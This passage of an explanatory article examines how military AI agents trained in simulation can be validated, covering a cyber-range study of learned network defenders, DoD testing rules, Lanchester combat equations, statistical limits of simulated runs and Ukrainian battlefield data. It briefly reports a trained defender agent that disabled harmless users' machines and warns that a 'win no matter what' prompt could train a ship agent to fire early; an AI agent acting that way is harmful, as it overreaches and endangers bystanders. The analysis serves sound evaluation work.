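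Repeating a game with the same model can't replace that comparison, because every run has the same bias. The War on the Rocks team compare it to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. One sentence in a prompt could therefore decide how aggressive the ship agent's enemy is. If that sentence is an order to a simulated navy to win no matter what, training will favour an agent that shoots early.

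### What cyber defence can measure

Network defence allows a better check on simulated training than naval warfare does, because engineers can build a working copy of a network and attack it without hurting anyone. For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) in Sweden trained defending agents in a simple simulator, then moved them to a network of 37 virtual machines running real software. An automated attacker called Lore tried to break in for two hours at a time while simulated office workers sent email and opened files. The defender could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network.

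Every machine that Lore took over or the defender disabled added to the defender's costs. The researchers had Lore either take the fastest route to the payroll machine or explore more widely. The table gives average costs with the office workers present, and lower figures are better for the defender.

| Defender | Attacker heads for payroll | Attacker explores |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
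| Follows a hand-written rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned, without false alarms in training | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned, with false alarms in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operator | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The learned agent trained without false alarms was the best at stopping Lore but had the highest overall cost, because it kept disabling the machines of harmless users. Adding a 1 per cent rate of false and missed alarms to the simulator cut the agent's costs by 40 to 56 per cent. In this case, simulating harmless activity more realistically helped a great deal, even with no change to the enemy. The ship agent likewise needs realistic simulated airliners.

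The attacker's behaviour still made the largest difference to the results. Compared with doing nothing, the better learned agent reduced losses by about a fifth against the exploring attacker but doubled them against the direct one. A navy that tested the agent against only one attacker could decide to use it or reject it, depending on which attacker it chose. People handled both attackers well, almost certainly because they could recognise a false alarm, but only five took part.

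Programs that play the attacker can also depend heavily on the simulator they were trained in. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacking agent that won 99.1 per cent of its games in one network simulator. They then matched up the observations and actions by hand so that it could play in a second simulator, where it won 47.4 per cent. Some of the drop may be because the second simulator is harder. A version with an extra neural network, meant to make the two simulators look alike, won 60.5 per cent in the first and 45.2 per cent in the second, so the gap shrank mainly because the agent got worse in the first.

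In a third simulator, though, the hand-matched agent won no games and the version with the extra network won all 20. Saika and colleagues leave full tests on working machines to later research. Until those tests are done, a defender who trains against such an attacker can't be sure how much of the attacker's skill is knowledge of networks rather than of one simulator.

The attacker on the Swedish network was still a program, so the experiment tested the move from simulated machines to working ones more directly than the move from simulated opponents to human ones. Researchers could study the second move by hiring skilled intruders to attack the same network, or by comparing Lore's choices with records of real break-ins, which happen every day. Comparable records of attacks on warships are harder to get, because such attacks are much rarer and the people who plan them don't publish their records.

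## Can a combat simulation be validated without a war?

In peacetime, engineers can check a simulated radar or missile against measurements from a test range, much as the Swedish researchers tested their agents on working machines. They can't measure how a foreign navy would behave in a war it hasn't fought, and every substitute for such measurements has serious gaps.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

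The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, requires three checks on any simulation that supports its decisions. Its 2024 instruction on modelling defines verification as checking that a simulation matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation compares the simulation with the real world for a particular use, and accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for that use.

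Suppose the specification for the ship simulator gives an incoming missile a speed of 700 metres a second. If a typing error makes it fly at 70, verification should catch the mistake. If the program uses 700 but the real missile flies at 900, the simulator passes verification but should fail validation. An official might still accredit it for teaching radio procedure, where the missile's speed hardly matters, but not for testing the ship agent.

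Each armed service has the final say on models of its own forces, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on models of foreign forces. In a simulated foreign attack on a Navy warship, the Navy would therefore approve the model of the ship, and the agency would approve the model of the attacker.

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets stricter rules for when simulated results replace live ones in an official test of a weapon. The manual wouldn't normally cover a simulator used only for training. Testers must decide at the start how much uncertainty they can accept. They then use the simulation to predict the result of a live test, run the test, compare the prediction with the outcome and refine the model. They may not validate a simulation with the data its developers used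 to create, fit or train it.

Live data can come from tests, training or combat. Without them, testers can vary the simulation's assumptions, compare it with a more detailed simulation or ask experts. But the manual warns that a lack of live data may rule out accreditation. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can waive the requirement to accredit a simulation before its official runs.

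### Rules for autonomous weapons and AI

The department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. This standard is about as good as sceptics could ask for, but testers still have to find a suitable adversary.

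The Department of Defense has a separate manual for AI, *Operational Test and Evaluation … of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2024). It requires an independent set of test data that developers never see and that includes cases unlike those in training. The manual explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it would not apply to the ship agent, which learns by reinforcement. If it did apply, testers would keep a private collection of attackers, some using deceptions that the engineers had not modelled.

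The manual also allows synthetic test data and tells testers to use existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning. If the developers worked from the same planning scenarios, secret test cases could still contain the assumptions that shaped the training.

The Department of Defense published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and a companion guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) in September. In May, the U.S. Army updated its policy on all three checks in *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (2025).

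The weapons directive is also due to change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has endorsed a draft law containing the requirement for human judgement, which would make that requirement harder for a future secretary to drop.

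Congress had already told the department to set up a team by June 2026 to write common standards and testing procedures for AI models. In April, *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) found that each service's testers still chose their own statistical methods, sample sizes and adversarial tests. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, points out that the Navy doesn't have to look at the Air Force's evidence for a similar system. Hegseth's January strategy also set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. The modelling manual is a departmental rule, so the board might be able to waive parts of it.

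The same Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Under the modelling manual, operational testers accredit the simulations they use. A command that wants to field a weapon could therefore be accrediting the simulations used to justify it. The services already have their own test agencies, so this conflict of interest would not be new.

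### Why the enemy is the hard part

Testers can check a simulation of a missile's flight against recorded tracks. The modelling manual allows them to use physical laws to extend such data to conditions they have not tried, so tracks measured over 20 kilometres can support a prediction for 25. There is no such law for predicting what a captain would do in his second week of war from how he behaves on exercise.

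When data are scarce, the manual suggests breaking a model into parts and validating each part and the connections between parts. The ship simulator has at least five parts: the radar, the missiles, the ship's movement, the civil air traffic and the attacker's decisions. A test range can provide data on the first three.

Civil traffic has an even better referent, because thousands of airliners broadcast their positions every day. Engineers could measure how often airliners leave their routes or miss a radio call, although a war would change the traffic. For the attacker's decisions, analysts rely on published doctrine, intercepted messages, exercises watched from a distance and the history of other wars. The Defense Intelligence Agency can judge whether a simulated attacker is consistent with this evidence, but it can't run the attack to see whether the real one would behave the same way.

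An error in the simulated attacker's decisions can outweigh the accuracy of everything else in a simulator, so passing on four parts out of five doesn't make it 80 per cent valid.

### Lanchester's equations

Past battles are the main source of real data on combat between large forces. Researchers have used them most often to test a set of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let x be the number of fighters on one side and y the number on the other. Let a be the rate at which each x fighter puts opponents out of action, and b the rate for each y fighter. If everyone can see and aim at a target, then

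dx/dt = −b y

dy/dt = −a x

Here dx/dt is how fast x changes, so each side's losses depend on how many opponents are shooting at it. This means a x² − b y² stays constant throughout the battle, and the squared terms give this version its name, the square law. The side with the larger term wins. Doubling a force's numbers helps it as much as making each fighter four times as effective.

If both sides instead fire blindly into an area, a crowded target loses more people:

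dx/dt = −b x y

dy/dt = −a x y

Under this linear law, a x − b y stays constant, so doubling a side's numbers helps it only as much as doubling each fighter's effectiveness. In a third version, the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend only on its own size.

### Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk

In 1954 J. H. Engel tested the square law on the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. He had daily figures for American strength and knew that there were about 21,500 Japanese defenders at the start and almost none at the end. The law matched the daily American figures very closely. In the fitted model, each defender put 0.0544 Americans out of action a day, and each American put 0.0106 defenders out of action.

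Engel's test was weaker than he implied by calling his paper a verification. He calculated the two rates from the total losses, so the model was bound to get the totals about right, and only the shape of the curve between the start and the end tested the law. He also had no daily figures for the Japanese, so he could not check that half of the model.

Historians later compiled daily figures for both sides in the Ardennes, where Germany attacked in December 1944. Jerome Bracken found in 1995 that the linear law fitted these figures. Three years later Ronald Fricker used data from the whole campaign, added air attacks, and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

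In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes studied the Ardennes campaign together with the 1943 tank battle of Kursk. Many versions of the equations fitted about equally well, which explains why earlier researchers had reached different answers from the same campaign. None of the square, linear and logarithmic laws fitted particularly well or was consistently better than the others.

These equations reduce an army to a single number, so a modern simulation that follows every vehicle could be accurate despite their poor record. But it has far more quantities to adjust and only the same battles to check them against.

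### Fitting an old battle and predicting a new one

Two models can match the same battle exactly and still predict different winners for the next one. Suppose 100 Blue fighters once destroyed a Red force of 50 and had 80 left. Either law can reproduce this result if an analyst chooses the right ratio of Red's effectiveness to Blue's. The table shows what each fitted law predicts if Red brings 100 fighters.

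| Law | Red's effectiveness divided by Blue's | Known battle: 100 Blue against 50 Red | New battle: 100 Blue against 100 Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.44 | Blue wins with 80 left | Red wins with 55 left |
| Linear | 0.40 | Blue wins with 80 left | Blue wins with 60 left |

The known battle gives no reason to prefer either law. An agent trained in a simulator built on the linear law would learn to accept an even fight, and would be destroyed if the square law were right. This is why the department forbids testers from validating a simulation with the data used to fit it.

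An analyst could fit a model to one battle and test it on another, but battles differ in weapons, ground, weather and training. The attrition rates from Iwo Jima describe dug-in infantry on a small island and would be useless for tanks at Kursk. Forecasts made before a war are a fairer test, and they have sometimes failed badly. Some forecasts published before the 1991 Gulf War predicted thousands of American deaths, but about 150 Americans died in battle.

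### What 3,000 clean runs prove

The gap between a simulation and a real war also limits what a perfect test score can show. If the ship agent fails in a share p of simulated encounters, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 3/n bound mentioned earlier comes from setting this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the navy can be 95 per cent confident that the agent fails in fewer than 0.1 per cent of simulated encounters.

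Now assume that 5 per cent of real encounters involve some behaviour that the simulation leaves out, and that the agent fails in 40 per cent of those. Both figures are invented. If the simulation is accurate for all the other encounters, the real failure rate could be as high as

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40% = 0.095% + 2% ≈ 2.1%

That is 21 times the rate the clean runs seemed to guarantee. The next table varies the two assumptions and the number of runs.

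| Share of real encounters missing from the simulation (assumed) | Failure rate in those encounters (assumed) | Real failure rate after 3,000 clean runs, at most | After 3 million clean runs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 0.50% | 0.40% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| 5% | 40% | 2.10% | 2.00% |
| 20% | 40% | 8.08% | 8.00% |

Running the simulation a thousand times as often barely changes the result, because the extra runs shrink only the first term in the sum. The modelling manual likewise separates statistical uncertainty, which falls as samples accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from an unknown but constant error and does not depend on the number of samples.

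A small number of realistic trials would be more useful. If the agent fails in 2 per cent of real encounters, about 150 trials drawn from real conditions would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one failure. Drawing such trials is difficult because the navy doesn't know what the missing 5 per cent contains. The enemy can also raise that share by repeating a deception that works.

### Exercises and red teams as substitutes

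Instrumented exercises come closest to war in physical detail. In US Army exercises, lasers replace bullets, and sensors record where everyone was and who hit whom. The records capture late reports, crossed radar tracks and tired officers, so they might help with the fog of war, which the Air Force doesn't know how to put into its games. They are less reliable on how people behave under fire, because nobody in an exercise expects to die. Leaves can also block a laser where a bullet would pass through, so even the recorded hits depend on a kind of model.

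Human red teams can help estimate how much the simulation leaves out. A navy could ask experienced officers to plan 60 attacks on the ship, then count the plans the simulator could not represent. If there were three such plans, the estimate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence range from about 1 to 14 per cent. If there were none, the 3/n rule would put the share below 5 per cent. This would replace a guess with a measurement, but only of attacks that friendly officers can invent. Plans by the same few officers would also not be independent, so the navy would need many separate teams.

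The test costs less than a live trial because no aircraft have to fly. Engineers would also learn from the results what to add to the simulator. After adding it, they would need a new red team, because the old team's plans would have become part of the model's data.

### Who can train on Ukraine's data

Ukraine has a very large record of real combat, which exercises lack. On 12 March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could use this record to train AI for drones, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, describes a continuously growing collection of millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Ukraine already uses these images to train neural networks that recognise ground and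 air targets.

The offer covers Ukrainian companies and foreign partners, who train their models on a ministry-run platform without direct access to sensitive databases. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* describes the foreign partners as "eligible allies" and the purpose as training semi-autonomous weapons. The ministry's announcement doesn't list the eligible countries or give a price. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, see the data as strategic leverage for Kyiv, so access may depend on diplomacy as well as a developer's needs.

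The images are a strong test of sensing, because a developer can use them to find out whether a network trained on simulated tanks recognises real ones that are burnt, muddy or half-hidden. They provide much less evidence about decisions, because a picture of a vehicle doesn't show what its commander had been told, what he feared or what he would have done if the drone had come from another direction. Footage may also be missing from flights that jamming cut short, which are the flights a developer most needs to study.

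The secure platform protects Ukrainian secrets, but it may make independent checks harder if outsiders can't inspect the original records. Developers would also have to keep some of the data out of training, because American testers could not validate a system with the same images used to train it. None of the data shows how a navy would use a false civilian identity to attack a warship.

### How soon a model of the enemy goes out of date

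War data lose value as the enemy changes. Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, it hit them 6 per cent of the time. If the hit rate fell by the same proportion each day, it halved about every 12 days.

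For major programmes, the modelling manual requires managers to submit their final plan for checking a simulation at least 30 days before the test or accreditation. At Excalibur's rate of decline, a shell that hit 70 per cent of the time at submission would hit about 12 per cent a month later. Courtney reports that getting permission to run new software on a service's networks routinely takes another three to six months.

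Excalibur is probably an extreme case, because it depended heavily on a satellite signal that Russia could jam. Some parts of a model become outdated much faster than others. A missile's top speed may stay the same for a decade, while the frequencies an enemy jams can change in a day.

Some changes also make the old model irrelevant. During 2024, Russian units began flying drones controlled through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. A simulator that covered every plausible jamming strength would still not have included these drones.

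Hegseth drew a similar lesson on 30 September, when he announced plans for the autonomous warfare command. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes him as saying that Ukraine shows the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Fast retraining would help, but each new policy needs its own tests because, according to the department's AI manual, the same training data can produce different models on different runs.

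Engineers could save time by updating only the outdated parts of the simulator and repeating the tests that depend on them. But they would still be learning about a method the enemy had already used. A navy at peace would be worse off, because it might not see its opponent's new methods until the first attack.

### Wargames without a feedback loop

The department requires its testers to compare a simulation's predictions with live results, but critics say it does nothing comparable for wargames. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, writes in *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready* that the department does no overall empirical study of what its wargames achieve and doesn't require standard reports of their findings, costs or outcomes. The group also warns of "negative learning", in which players learn a wrong lesson and nobody corrects it.

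Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) adds that the department has no measures of whether a wargame worked and that its central archive is full of half-documented games. Such an archive would also be poor training data, because an imitation policy needs to know what the players could see when they made each decision. The group wants a new centre to set standards and collect the results. The group isn't neutral, and neither article includes its own data, but the complaint is specific enough that the department could disprove it by publishing its evaluations.

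No official reply has come to light. The closest is a comment on another subject in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which works for the country's highest-ranking military officer, said that a revision of targeting doctrine drew on lessons from "exercises, wargames" and other sources. This counts against the group's claim that wargames make no difference to doctrine, but it doesn't show that anyone checked whether the lessons were true before adding them.

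The group's favourite example of success has the same weakness. The group credits the US Navy's games between the world wars with showing that aircraft carriers could operate independently of battleships, and links this to the victory at Midway in 1942. The games may well have helped, but the Navy also ran large exercises at sea in those years, and nobody can tell from the outcome of one battle how much the games contributed and how much was due to codebreaking, luck or Japanese mistakes.

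A better check would be for players and modellers to write down, before the fighting, what they expect and how confident they are. Analysts could then compare these forecasts with what happens in the next exercise or campaign. If events given a 70 per cent chance happened only 40 per cent of the time, the department would know that its games produced overconfidence. It could use this year's campaign in the Middle East to compare earlier games with a real opponent's decisions, if somebody kept the predictions.
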